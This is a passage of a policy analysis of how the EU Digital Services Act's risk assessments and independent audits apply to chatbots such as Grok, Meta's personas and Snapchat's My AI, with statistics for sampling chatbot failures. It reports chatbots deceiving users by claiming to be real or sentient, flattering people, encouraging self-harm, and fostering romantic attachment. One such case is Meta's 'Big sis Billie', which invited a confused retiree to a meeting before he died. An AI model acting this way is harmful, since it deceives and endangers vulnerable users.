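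Article 34 covers foreseeable effects, and research changes what is foreseeable. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* describes a survey in which experts failed to predict that fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful data can make it misaligned more broadly, so it would have been unfair to expect a platform to predict it. Now that the result is well known, a company that fine-tunes its chatbot for a narrow task, such as selling shoes, should also check its answers on unrelated topics, such as marriage. A yearly report could state whether the company makes these checks, although the company may release a new fine-tuned version long before the next report.

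### Long conversations

A chatbot can also leave its usual character even when the operator changes nothing. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an early experiment that found significant drift from an assigned personality within eight rounds of conversation.

Lu and colleagues used the Assistant Axis to find out which conversations make models drift from their assistant persona. They had other AI models play users in four kinds of conversation, running 100 of each kind for up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant persona when simulated users wanted help with coding or writing. They drifted when users talked about emotional problems or pressed the models about their own consciousness. In one case, a simulated user said they would never talk to anyone else again, and the model Qwen promised to be with them forever.

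The persona drift depended mostly on the user's latest message, and much less on the model's persona one turn earlier. Practical questions brought the model back to its usual persona. A test therefore has to include the kinds of conversation that cause drift, as well as long conversations.

The researchers also tried a remedy that they call activation capping, which stops the model from moving too far from the assistant. At selected layers of the network, it replaces the activation *h* with:

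*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *v* is the direction of the Assistant Axis, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ measures how far the activation *h* lies along it, and τ is the lowest value allowed. For example, if *v* has length 1 and τ is 5, the formula raises a value of 3 to 5 but leaves a value of 7 unchanged. Capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60% in a test with prompts designed to make the models adopt harmful characters, with no loss of performance on the researchers' four benchmarks. But the three models were fairly small, and the drift experiment didn't use real users.

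*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who said that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. About 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o. The chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express romantic interest within the next three messages. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of those cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

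Because the study selected people who had come to harm, it can't show how common such conversations are, but it can provide realistic tests for newer models. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) replayed parts of 18 people's conversations from the study up to a user's message, asked a different model for the next reply, and had another AI judge it. GPT-5.4 gave replies with delusional content, such as endorsing a user's delusion or claiming to be sentient, 15.6% of the time, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o and about 70% for a version of Grok 4.20. The judge agreed with human ratings only 77.9% of the time in earlier checks, but its errors are unlikely to explain such large differences.

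Conversation history also affected the replies. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. A provider that tests only opening messages will therefore underestimate the risk to the people who use its chatbot most. This risk belongs under mental well-being in Article 34, and it has been easy to foresee since at least 2025, when the press began reporting such cases. Because the problem lasts for months, a yearly report could show it well, but only if the provider examines long conversations.

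### Meta's personas

Meta's "Big sis Billie" persona went wrong even without a long conversation. In autumn 2023 Meta introduced 28 AI characters, many of them linked to celebrities. One was Billie, a supportive older sister with the face of the model Kendall Jenner. Meta deleted the characters within a year but kept a variant of Billie, with a different face, on Facebook Messenger.

*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) describes the case of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man living in New Jersey who had suffered a stroke and had begun to have bouts of confusion. His first message to the Meta chatbot was just the letter "T". The chatbot flirted with him, although he never asked for romance, and suggested that they meet. When he repeatedly asked whether it was real, it answered, "I'm REAL and I'm sitting here blushing because of YOU!" It then gave him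 a street address in New York and a door code. On 25 March 2025 he fell while hurrying to catch a train to New York, and he died three days later. Meta declined to comment on his death.

The transcript is only about a thousand words. It began with a warning that the messages were AI-generated, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed the warning off the screen. "AI" appeared in small type under Billie's name. A blue check mark, which Meta uses to show that a profile is authentic, appeared beside the profile picture. Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter found that Billie and other Meta personas were still flirting with users, suggesting meetings and claiming to be real.

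In August 2025 Horwitz also revealed the internal rules for Meta's chatbots, a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the rules. They allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", but not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They did not restrict chatbots from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet.

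Meta confirmed the document was authentic and removed the passages on romantic talk with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said they "were and are erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and acknowledged that Meta had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta did not change the provisions allowing romantic role-play with adults, and it declined to share the revised rules.

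The rules on children clearly fall under Article 34's risks to minors and the rights of the child. Wongbandue's case concerns physical and mental well-being, and probably consumer protection, because the product gave false information about what it was. The DSA did not apply to his chats in the US. In the EU, Meta might argue that Messenger falls outside Facebook's designation because it is private messaging, as it could with WhatsApp. The AI Act's disclosure rule would also help much less if a chatbot labelled as AI then told users it was human.

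Meta had reason to foresee the harm, since its staff wrote down what the chatbots could say. US Senator Edward Markey had written to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about the chatbots in September 2023, and the Wall Street Journal had reported that they flirted with teenagers. *Does Meta Care About User Safety?* (Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) cites reports that Zuckerberg largely ignored objections from staff. An age check would not have protected Wongbandue, and the legal scholar Robert Mahari points out in Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies* (2025) that children are not the only vulnerable users.

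A yearly assessment was frequent enough to cover Billie, which existed in some form for nearly two years, but its weakness would have been relying on official policy. Stone said that Meta's policies prohibited sexualised role-play between adults and minors. A risk report could have repeated this truthfully even while the working rules allowed romantic talk with children. Someone outside the company would have had to read those rules or talk to the chatbot from a 13-year-old's account to discover the difference.

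Schroeder and Tobin-Miyaji, of the privacy group EPIC, also criticise Meta's plan to have AI assess the risks of new features. They warn that an AI trained on Meta's past decisions would learn to approve similar products. The worry is reasonable, but people approved Meta's chatbot rules, so keeping people in charge of the assessments would not be enough.

### Public and private failures

Grok's posts drew complaints almost immediately. Wongbandue's family read Billie's messages only the day after his fall, when they looked through his phone.

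A public persona failure resembles an illegal or hateful post, so the DSA's older tools for reporting and removing posts work fairly well once it has happened. But a single reply can do widespread damage, so providers need to prevent even rare failures.

A failure in a private chat usually harms one user at a time, and any single message may look harmless. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, imagines a companion chatbot that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises always to be there. A moderator would find nothing to remove, but hundreds of such messages may together cause harm. This becomes a systemic risk when the same design affects many people this way, which the provider can discover only by studying groups of users over time.

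The distinction also affects emergency responses. Freezing the @grok account stopped the public posts at once. If the same fault had affected Grok's private chats, which stayed open, freezing the account would not have helped the people using them.

### Whether emotional dependence is a systemic risk

Emotional dependence has no agreed definition, but it roughly means relying on a chatbot for comfort so heavily that it damages the rest of a person's life. Many people turn to chatbots for emotional support. Moore and colleagues collect several figures on this in their study of chat logs, and Markey cites another. European figures appear in *When AI Becomes Your Child's Best Friend*, by the campaign group SOMI, and in *Wenn der neue Freund einem Konzern gehört* (2026) and *Mein Kumpel, der KI-Bot* (2026), both by the German organisation Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie.

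| Group | Finding | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK adults | Use AI for emotional purposes every week | 8% | Moore and colleagues |
| US teenagers | Use generative AI for emotional support | 13% | Moore and colleagues |
| US teenagers | Regularly use AI for companionship | 52% | Moore and colleagues |
| US teenagers | Have used an AI companion at least once | 72% | Markey |
| Germans aged 15 to 22 | Use or have used AI as an emotional companion | A third | Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie |
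| Children aged 10 to 17 | Feel that a chatbot understands them better than a person does | About a third | Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie |
| Dutch AI users aged 16 to 34 | Sometimes tell a chatbot more than the person closest to them | 23% | SOMI |
| Conversations with Claude | Are about emotional support, advice or companionship | 2.9% | Moore and colleagues |

None of these figures measures dependence. A teenager who confides in a chatbot after a bad day may be well. The figures also vary greatly with the question asked, from 13% to 72% among US teenagers. The figure for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, is low partly because it counts conversations rather than people. Someone who has 40 conversations about homework and one about loneliness would add little to it, but would count fully in a survey.

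Dependence can be argued to be a systemic risk because Article 34 includes serious harm to a person's mental well-being. The Commission has already applied the DSA to compulsive use of social media. In February 2026 it provisionally found that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, and the European Commission (2026) lists proceedings against Instagram and Facebook on similar grounds. On a large platform, even rare dependence could affect many people. If a tenth of Snapchat's 102 million monthly EU users talked to My AI and one in 1,000 of those became dependent, that would be about 10,000 people.

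Some evidence suggests that a chatbot's design contributes. Moore and colleagues found that conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. This could mean that such messages keep people talking, or that people who are already attached talk for longer. The risk also extends to chatbots that aren't sold as companions. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) calls the distinction between companion and general chatbots unhelpful for policy, because people use general chatbots for companionship too.

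A counterargument is that attachment is often harmless or even useful. Moore and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with a waiting list. ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) argues that parents should be the first to deal with children's attachment to chatbots, because families differ and sweeping restrictions ignore those differences. Only a tiny share of families use parental controls, which weakens this argument.

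A company could also argue that many users' private troubles do not amount to a systemic risk, and that the TikTok case proves little. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the finding is preliminary and that TikTok calls it "categorically false". The finding also concerns features such as endless scrolling, which a chatbot doesn't have. Negreiro and Anaç (2026), researchers for the European Parliament, note that the EU has no specific legal framework for AI companions but say the DSA may apply. Goutbeek (2026), of the European Policy Centre, argues that the existing rules are insufficient.

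The case for including dependence in a risk assessment is stronger than the case against. Article 34 requires providers to look for foreseeable effects, and the assessment should establish how common and serious those effects are. It would be much harder to prove that a particular chatbot makes enough people dependent to put its provider in breach of the duty to reduce risks. The Commission would probably struggle to prove this with the surveys available now unless it also had the company's own data.

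The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed on 17 September 2026, may make part of this argument unnecessary for minors. It would cover AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use, including those below the DSA's threshold. According to Roeingh, providers would have to assess risks before launch and avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Platforms could not switch on embedded chatbots automatically or display them prominently to minors.

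Roeingh doubts that providers can tell where attachment becomes dependence, especially when the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. The proposal's rule on memory also requires hard judgments. By default, a chatbot could not use what a minor had told it in earlier conversations. The proposal's reason is that lasting memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time. But if a child mentions suicide, a chatbot that cannot use that information in the next conversation may miss the danger. The proposal therefore makes an exception for safety, and the provider would have to decide which of a child's disclosures to keep.

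## What the independent auditors check and what they have found

The yearly independent audit covers the provider's duties to assess and reduce its systemic risks, so in principle an outsider reviews how the provider handled its chatbot even if nobody has complained. In three rounds of audits, the auditors have mostly checked documents and procedures. Neither of X's first two auditors reported testing Grok under these duties.

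### How an audit works

The Commission adopted the detailed audit rules on 20 October 2023 (Google, 2025). The provider may choose any independent firm with proven expertise in risk management, technical competence and professional ethics. The audit also covers the rules on independence, so auditors have to check their own independence. In X's 2025 audit, for example, the accounting firm BDO inspected records and determined that it had not sold X any related services in the previous year.

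The provider also sets much of the standard it is audited against. For the first audit of Microsoft's search engine Bing, by Deloitte (Microsoft, 2024), Microsoft's managers decided which duties applied and developed benchmarks where the law was vague. Deloitte considered whether these choices were appropriate, then measured Bing against both the DSA's text and Microsoft's benchmarks.

Auditors gather evidence in two main ways. They can test a control, which is a procedure the company uses to stay compliant, or they can check the result directly, which they call substantive testing. If the duty is to tell people what happened after they reported an illegal post, an auditor testing the control might check that software sends the notices and that a manager reviews any failures. In a substantive test, the auditor might take 100 reports and check whether each person got a notice.

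FTI Consulting's *Independent Audit* (2024), the first audit of X, relied on public information, internal documents, written answers from X and interviews with its staff. FTI also tried parts of the product. X had stated that its tool for reporting illegal content was available only in the EU, but FTI found that it worked worldwide.

FTI itself defined the required "reasonable assurance" as "a level of comfort short of a guarantee" that is adequate given the likely benefits. Deloitte and BDO followed an international standard for assurance work, while FTI used standards for auditing information systems.

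The auditor then reaches a conclusion on each duty and combines these conclusions into an overall opinion. BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) states that the overall opinion is positive only if every conclusion is positive, and that one negative conclusion makes it negative. A company that sends some notices late can therefore get the same overall opinion as one that has ignored a serious risk to children.

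The provider then responds to the recommendations. In its *Audit Implementation Report* (2024), X accepted some small ones, such as fixing a confusing path to its contact forms, but refused those that mattered most for systemic risks.

### The first round

EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of the 19 audits published in 2024. Every report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026), but only 11% of the conclusions on individual duties were negative, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG competes for work in the field it is describing.

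The auditors were less critical on systemic risks. Albert reviewed all 19 reports and found that most opinions on Articles 34 and 35 were "positive" or "positive with comments". AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok received disclaimers of opinion on these articles, and only X received negative opinions.

Albert found that auditors had largely checked whether a company had documented a process for assessing risks, linked each risk to a mitigation measure, and produced paperwork that broadly matched the law. The auditors tended to recommend clearer policies and better records, including on when to do an ad hoc risk assessment.

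The auditors paid much less attention to whether the measures worked. TikTok's first assessment described a tool that lets minors and parents limit daily screen time, but the Knight-Georgetown Institute found that neither the assessment nor the audit considered its effectiveness. The institute also points out that the Commission's audit rules do not recommend standard definitions, methods or datasets.

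Without shared standards, the same audit opinion can mean different things. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compares how auditors assessed eight platforms' compliance with the duty to let users declare advertising in their posts. The auditors judged all eight compliant, though they seem to have interpreted the duty differently and checked compliance with varying rigor. That duty is fairly narrow, and auditors have far more room to differ over whether a company has properly assessed a chatbot's effect on mental health.

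### What FTI found at X

FTI gave X negative conclusions on two central duties: to consider how its systems influence each risk (Article 34(2)) and to reduce the risks (Article 35(1)). The risk assessment FTI examined, from September 2023, did not explicitly consider how recommender systems, content moderation and advertising affected each risk. X told FTI that it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but FTI never saw that assessment.

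FTI also criticised the risk scores. In the section on sales of illegal products, X had listed five risks and five controls without linking any control to a particular risk. X then halved the risk score without indicating how much the controls were supposed to reduce the risk. FTI found similar gaps elsewhere in the assessment.

FTI also criticized X for treating "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", its policy of leaving some borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people, purely as a safeguard. FTI wanted X to also consider the risks of leaving the posts up. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that a platform presents as a safety feature. For instance, Grok provides context for posts on X, which could correct a false claim or introduce a new false one.

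FTI found that X judged its mitigation controls by how much prohibited content users reported after its systems had missed it, and could not identify any other measure of effectiveness. FTI wrote that X did not seem to understand the need for such measures, or did not regard them as relevant. It recommended stronger age checks and a way to detect and label generated images.

FTI was probably too strict in judging X on each type of mitigation in Article 35. It found X non-compliant on age verification, for example. The article lists these as measures a provider "may include, where applicable", so a provider can comply without using all of them if it reduces its risks in other ways.

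The report is also inconsistent about the assessment as a whole. FTI called it "logical" under Article 34(1), the general duty to assess risks, and criticised only its lateness, but under Article 34(2) it wrote that many scores fell "without any material logic".

FTI still went further than the other first-round auditors. One of its recommendations was that X make sure its risk assessments included "all current platform elements". FTI did not name Grok, but X built the chatbot into its service that year. If X had followed the advice, its 2025 assessment should have included Grok.

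### X's reply and its new auditor

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on Article 34(2). It wrote that the Commission was already investigating its compliance, that the meaning of the article was uncertain, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. Under the heading for alternative measures, X wrote "Not applicable". X also declined the recommendations on Article 35, according to Albert.

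X had a point about the uncertainty, since the Commission decides what the DSA requires, subject to the courts. But that uncertainty hardly explains why X could not include every part of its service in a risk assessment or measure whether its safeguards worked. Both steps would have been useful under almost any interpretation of the law.

For the second round, X replaced FTI with BDO. The results differed sharply:

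| X's duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks (34(1)) | Positive with comments | No opinion |
| Consider how its systems influence them (34(2)) | Negative | No opinion |
| Keep the supporting documents (34(3)) | No conclusion | Positive |
| Reduce the risks (35(1)) | Negative | No opinion |
| Protect minors (28(1)) | Negative | Positive |

In the last row, the two firms seem to have asked different questions. FTI objected that X generally accepted whatever age a user gave. X declined to add age checks, arguing that its measures were proportionate and that the DSA did not oblige it to collect more personal data. A year later, BDO's published tests covered whether X removed users under 13 and restricted the personalised and unsuitable advertising shown to users under 18, but not whether X could tell that a user had lied about their age. X may also have improved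 its protections in the meantime.

Albert finds this change of auditor conspicuous because BDO belongs to an industry group, the European Contact Group, and the group's guidance made it predictable that BDO would withhold its opinion. Of the 19 services that had published two rounds of reports, only AliExpress and X had changed auditors. Changing auditors is not suspicious in itself, and some other EU rules require companies to do it periodically.

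### Why auditors withhold opinions

EY, Deloitte and KPMG also belong to the European Contact Group. The group's guidance is that if the Commission is investigating whether a provider complies with a duty, the auditor should in many cases give no conclusion on that duty. The group's stated reason is that the Commission may have important evidence the auditor has not seen. Albert thinks fear of liability is another motive, because a firm that gives a clear opinion could face legal or professional trouble if the Commission later disagrees.

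BDO withheld its opinion on ten of X's 75 auditable duties because, it wrote, it had not obtained enough documentation of the Commission's reasons or criteria to design suitable tests. For another 14 duties, there had been no events to examine, so BDO checked only how X planned to meet them. The remaining 51 received a "positive" or "positive with comments" conclusion.

BDO gave X a negative overall opinion, although it had not reached a negative conclusion on any individual duty. According to KPMG, the auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion in response to a similar number of investigations.

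The fear of contradiction has some basis. In 2024 FTI concluded that X complied with its duty to keep a public repository of advertisements, though FTI found the search function impractical. In December 2025 the Commission fined X partly over that repository. X had cited the audit in its defence, and the Commission answered that argument in a separate section of its decision (European Commission, 2026).

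That disagreement does not show that auditors should stay silent. The Commission considered the audit and reached its own conclusion, as it is entitled to. FTI said in its report that its findings did not prejudge any official proceedings, and other auditors could do the same.

Albert reports that the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel considers the legal basis for these disclaimers doubtful. The rules let an auditor explain why it could not examine something or reach a conclusion. But a Commission investigation does not prevent an auditor from reading the company's risk assessment, interviewing the people who wrote it and testing the product. FTI did much of this while the Commission was investigating X. An auditor without the Commission's evidence can still give an opinion based on its own evidence and state clearly what it could not see.

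When Albert wrote in December 2025, the Commission had not formally addressed the practice. But it does see a use for audits during enforcement. Under a plan described in the European Commission's *Commission accepts X's action plan*, an independent external audit will check the changes X has promised to make to its advertising repository and to researchers' access to public data.

Disclaimers of opinion weaken an audit most during a European Commission investigation, when the audit could be most useful. The Commission began investigating X's handling of systemic risks in December 2023, and these cases can last for years, especially if a company appeals. Under the industry guidance, X's auditor would probably also withhold an opinion on Grok's risks, which the Commission has been investigating since January 2026.

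### The second and third rounds

By KPMG's count, the positive share of auditors' conclusions on individual duties rose from 72% to 79% in 2025, and the negative share fell from 11% to 6%. But these shares and the share that was "positive with comments" add up to 100%, so the count appears to leave out duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. X's two negative conclusions on systemic risks would drop out of such a count when BDO declined to give an opinion, even if X had not improved.

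KPMG's separate figures for the risk duties do include withheld conclusions:

| Duty, 2025 | Positive | Positive with comments | Negative | No conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks (34(1)) | 32% | 45% | 5% | 18% |
| Consider how systems influence them (34(2)) | 41% | 36% | 5% | 18% |
| Keep the supporting documents (34(3)) | 87% | 9% | 4% | 0% |
| Reduce the risks (35(1)) | 30% | 43% | 9% | 17% |

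Auditors gave many more negative conclusions on some other duties. On the duty to tell people what happened to their reports and how to challenge the decision, 43% of conclusions were negative. Auditors are evidently willing to fail a paying client when the law sets a definite requirement they can check.

KPMG reports that most companies now have a general system for assessing risks. Auditors wanted better documentation of how companies assess new products and functions, and clearer links between mitigation measures and measurable controls. Both criticisms apply to chatbots, though KPMG makes them about the services in general.

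The third round of audit reports began appearing in late November 2026. Scott and Jahangir report that FTI again rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors, after the site refused for a second time to check every visitor's age. The case contrasts with X's, because Pornhub did not avoid a second negative finding by changing auditors. An auditor can therefore keep a client after a negative opinion, but the provider's power to replace its auditor remains a weakness in the system.

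### What the audits tested on chatbots

Grok is the clearest case. None of the 72 main findings in FTI's summary mentions the chatbot. The risk assessment FTI examined described X's services as of 31 July 2023, before X had built Grok into them. FTI's sections on Article 34 also record no notable changes to the audited systems during the year to August 2024.

BDO's audit covered late August 2024 to the end of June 2025, when Grok was part of X. That period ended a week before Grok's antisemitic posts and several months before the sexualised images. BDO wrote that it could not test the duties under investigation, which included assessing and reducing systemic risks, so it ran no tests of Grok under them. For its conclusion on minors, it noted that X had covered the risks to them in its 2023 risk assessment, which was done before Grok was added to X.

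Copilot in Bing was available during the period covered by Deloitte's first audit, August 2023 to May 2024. The Commission was already concerned about false answers and deepfakes, among other risks. According to EUbusiness' *Brussels step up pressure on Bing over generative AI risks*, it asked Microsoft about Copilot and an image generator in March 2024, and in May it demanded internal documents and data that Microsoft had left out of its first reply.

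Deloitte reached 27 positive and three negative conclusions on Bing and issued five disclaimers. Albert does not list Bing among the services with negative opinions or disclaimers on systemic risks. But Deloitte expressly gave no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", so even a positive conclusion on Bing's risk assessment would not mean that Deloitte had found Copilot's answers safe or accurate.

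Meta AI launched in the EU in March 2025, after the first audits. In the second round, Facebook and Instagram were among the services for which auditors withheld the largest share of conclusions, mainly because of the Commission's investigations. This limits what readers can learn about Meta AI from those audits.

The available findings are too general to show much about My AI or Google's AI features in Search. Snapchat received no negative conclusions in 2025, but KPMG does not link that result to any test of My AI. EY's first-round recommendation to Google on ad hoc assessments did not name any feature. KPMG's summary of the second-round findings on systemic risks mentions AI as an area of focus but describes no test of a chatbot.

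ChatGPT has not yet had a DSA audit because OpenAI's extra duties begin in January 2027. Since the chatbot is the product, its auditor will find it harder to treat it as a minor feature.

### What a check of procedures can show

Auditors can defend their focus on procedures because the DSA does not specify how many harmful answers a chatbot may give, and two competent auditors could choose different limits. BDO and Deloitte both warn that acceptable ways of measuring the same thing can give materially different results. If an auditor set its own limit and failed a company for exceeding it, the company could reasonably ask where the limit came from. An auditor can establish much more firmly whether the company tested a new model before release, who approved it, and what happened to complaints.

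Such checks could prevent harm. For example, an auditor could ask whether a company compares its chatbot's full instructions before and after each update, then inspect a sample of updates to see whether staff did so. That comparison could have caught the mistake behind Grok's antisemitic posts.

A random sample can miss skipped comparisons, though. Suppose a company makes 200 updates in a year and skips the comparison on ten of them. An auditor who inspects 25 updates at random has about a one-in-four chance of missing all ten. One skipped comparison may cause a serious failure, so the auditor should also examine emergency changes and every update that led to an incident.

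A larger problem is that a company can follow a sensible procedure and still release a harmful chatbot. An auditor who checked the tests and user trial that preceded OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 would have found most of the records in order. But those records would not have shown how readily the model flattered people, because OpenAI had not specifically tested for that.

A similar gap can appear with simpler features. AI Forensics' *Snapchat's DSA Ad Transparency* (2026) reports that Snapchat's public advertising repository was unavailable 99.7% of the time during an outside test in April 2026. Snapchat's previous audit had produced no negative conclusions. The auditor was not necessarily wrong, since the repository may have worked during the audited period, but the case shows that a past audit opinion can be a poor guide to how a product works today.

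Procedural checks can also miss what the company has left out. If an auditor only confirms that each risk on the company's list has a mitigation measure, a chatbot missing from the list will not affect the result. A simple remedy is for the auditor to open the app, list its main features and compare them with those in the risk assessment. This does not require an agreed limit on harmful answers, and in 2025 it would have shown that Grok was missing from X's risk assessment.

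The lack of standards is a reason to be cautious about pass marks, but auditors should still examine the product. FTI tried X's reporting tool, and BDO inspected X's advertising settings and feed controls. An auditor can likewise ask a chatbot for something it should refuse and report what happens, even if the Commission has not decided how many failures are acceptable.

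## How an auditor could test a chatbot's behaviour

The European Commission's audit rules, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), name "chat functionalities" that run on large language models as something auditors may have to assess. The recitals suggest tests in simulated environments and adversarial tests of the live product, in which the tester tries to make it fail. If an auditor reasonably doubts what the company has told it about a duty, it must test the company's compliance with that duty. The company must give the auditor access to its testing environments.

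The rules don't cover how to design such a test for a chatbot. A useful test needs a clear definition of failure, a known set of conversations to sample from, a reliable way to label the answers, and a record of which version of the chatbot produced them.

### From posts to generated answers

*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for auditing ordinary platforms. Auditors would draw a separate sample of posts for each systemic risk. They would usually divide the posts into groups, for example by language, and sample each group separately. They would also write a codebook of rules for classifying the posts, including any relevant law. At least two people would classify each post, the auditors would measure how often the classifications matched, and a team of specialists would settle disagreements.

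Most of this works for generated text, with some changes. A codebook for self-harm might count an answer as a failure if the user has mentioned wanting to die and the chatbot gives a method, encourages the idea or ignores what the user said. It would need rules for harder cases, such as a nurse who asks about overdoses. Coders should read whole conversations, because a chatbot's reply can look harmless without the messages before it. Sekwenz and colleagues make this point about posts, noting that "yes, let's do that" can look harmless until someone reads the antisemitic post above it.

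They also distinguish samples taken before moderation from samples taken after it. For a chatbot, these would be the model's draft and the filtered answer that reaches the user. An auditor who saw both could tell whether a low failure rate came from the model itself or from a filter that the company could remove in minutes.

An auditor should record the exact version behind every answer, and keep it fixed during a test if possible, because a model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared tests of one OpenAI model from August and October 2025. In August the model showed about ten times as much bad behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, as good behaviour, such as pushing back. In October the ratio was roughly reversed, under the same model name.

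### How many conversations it takes

Suppose an auditor checks *n* independent conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The table applies this to a chatbot that has 10 million conversations a day.

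| Conversations checked, all clean | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | About 11% | 1.1 million |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |

The first row is there because Sekwenz and colleagues found that EY, in its first DSA audits, typically checked 25 items when more than 250 were available. That can be enough to test a procedure that should work every time, such as sending a notice, but it provides very little information about rare harmful answers. Snapchat's first risk assessment used daily random samples with a margin of error of five percentage points, which Sekwenz and colleagues consider the best practice among the reports they read. But samples with that margin can't distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 100.

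A chatbot can also fail a large test even when its true failure rate is below the limit. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit in the fourth row, a sample of 30,000 conversations has a 22% chance of containing no failures. If the sample contains one failure, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the auditor would need about 47,000 conversations to support the same claim. The auditor should fix the sample size and the number of failures it will accept before starting, because otherwise it could keep adding conversations until the result looked acceptable.

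The conversations must also be independent. Sending 60 prompts 500 times each produces 30,000 answers, but the auditor learns about only 60 situations.

Some researchers try to estimate rare failures from fewer conversations. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely each test prompt is to produce a failure, then extrapolates from the worst prompts. It can use 1,000 queries to forecast the worst cases among 100,000, though the forecasts can depend on which prompts the testers choose. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) estimated failure rates as low as a few in 100,000 from about 1,000 labelled outputs. Its experiments used computer code, and for part of them a program could test whether each output worked. No such program exists for advice to a distressed teenager, so auditors should treat these methods as promising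 but not yet a substitute for a large sample.

### A new version every two weeks

A company that updates its chatbot every two weeks releases 26 versions a year. Testing every version to the standard of 1 in 10,000 would take 780,000 clean conversations a year.

An auditor might instead spread 30,000 conversations over the year, or about 1,150 per version. If none failed, the auditor could support a claim about the yearly average, but could rule out only failure rates above roughly 1 in 385 for any single version. Suppose one version fails in 1 of every 1,000 conversations. The auditor would have almost a one-in-three chance of seeing no failures from that version, while users would experience about 140,000 in two weeks.

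Article 12 of the audit rules requires a sample to represent the whole audited period and, where appropriate, to take account of relevant changes to the service. Testing only the version running when the auditor arrives would be cheaper, but it would fit poorly with this requirement. A sensible compromise would be to run a full test for new models and new tools, and a smaller test for other updates that focuses on the subjects where a failure would do the most harm.

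### Sampling where the risk is

Random sampling wastes an auditor's time when failures are rare, because almost everything they read is harmless. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) makes this point about classification software, and it applies equally to chatbots.

Suppose 1% of conversations mention self-harm, and dangerous answers about self-harm occur only in those. An overall rate of 1 dangerous answer in 10,000 conversations then means 1 in 100 within that group. The auditor can rule out that rate with 300 conversations from the group, instead of 30,000 from the whole service, if none contains a dangerous answer. But this depends on finding the right conversations. If the selection software misses people who hint at suicide without using the word, the test won't cover them.

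Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, has a way to reduce this problem. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that has sampled the platform's content every day for more than a year. Software gives each item a risk score, and riskier items have a higher chance of selection. The calculation then corrects for those chances. A simplified version for conversations is:

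estimated failure rate = Σ(*y*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ) ÷ Σ(1/*p*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the chance of selecting conversation *i*, and *y*ᵢ is 1 if it contains a failure and 0 if it doesn't. A conversation that was 50 times as likely to enter the sample counts for one-fiftieth as much. Every conversation has some chance of selection, so the auditor will occasionally find a failure in a conversation with a low risk score. That single failure will have a large weight and can push the estimate up sharply.

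Each language also needs its own sample, because a random sample may include too few conversations in less common languages. If 0.1% of conversations are in Maltese, a random sample of 30,000 will contain about 30 of them. If none of those 30 shows a failure, the auditor can rule out only failure rates above 10%. Checking 300 conversations in each of the EU's 24 official languages takes 7,200 in total and, if no failures appear, can rule out failure rates above 1% in every language. An auditor could also take each language's 300 from conversations about self-harm.

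### Long conversations and personal histories

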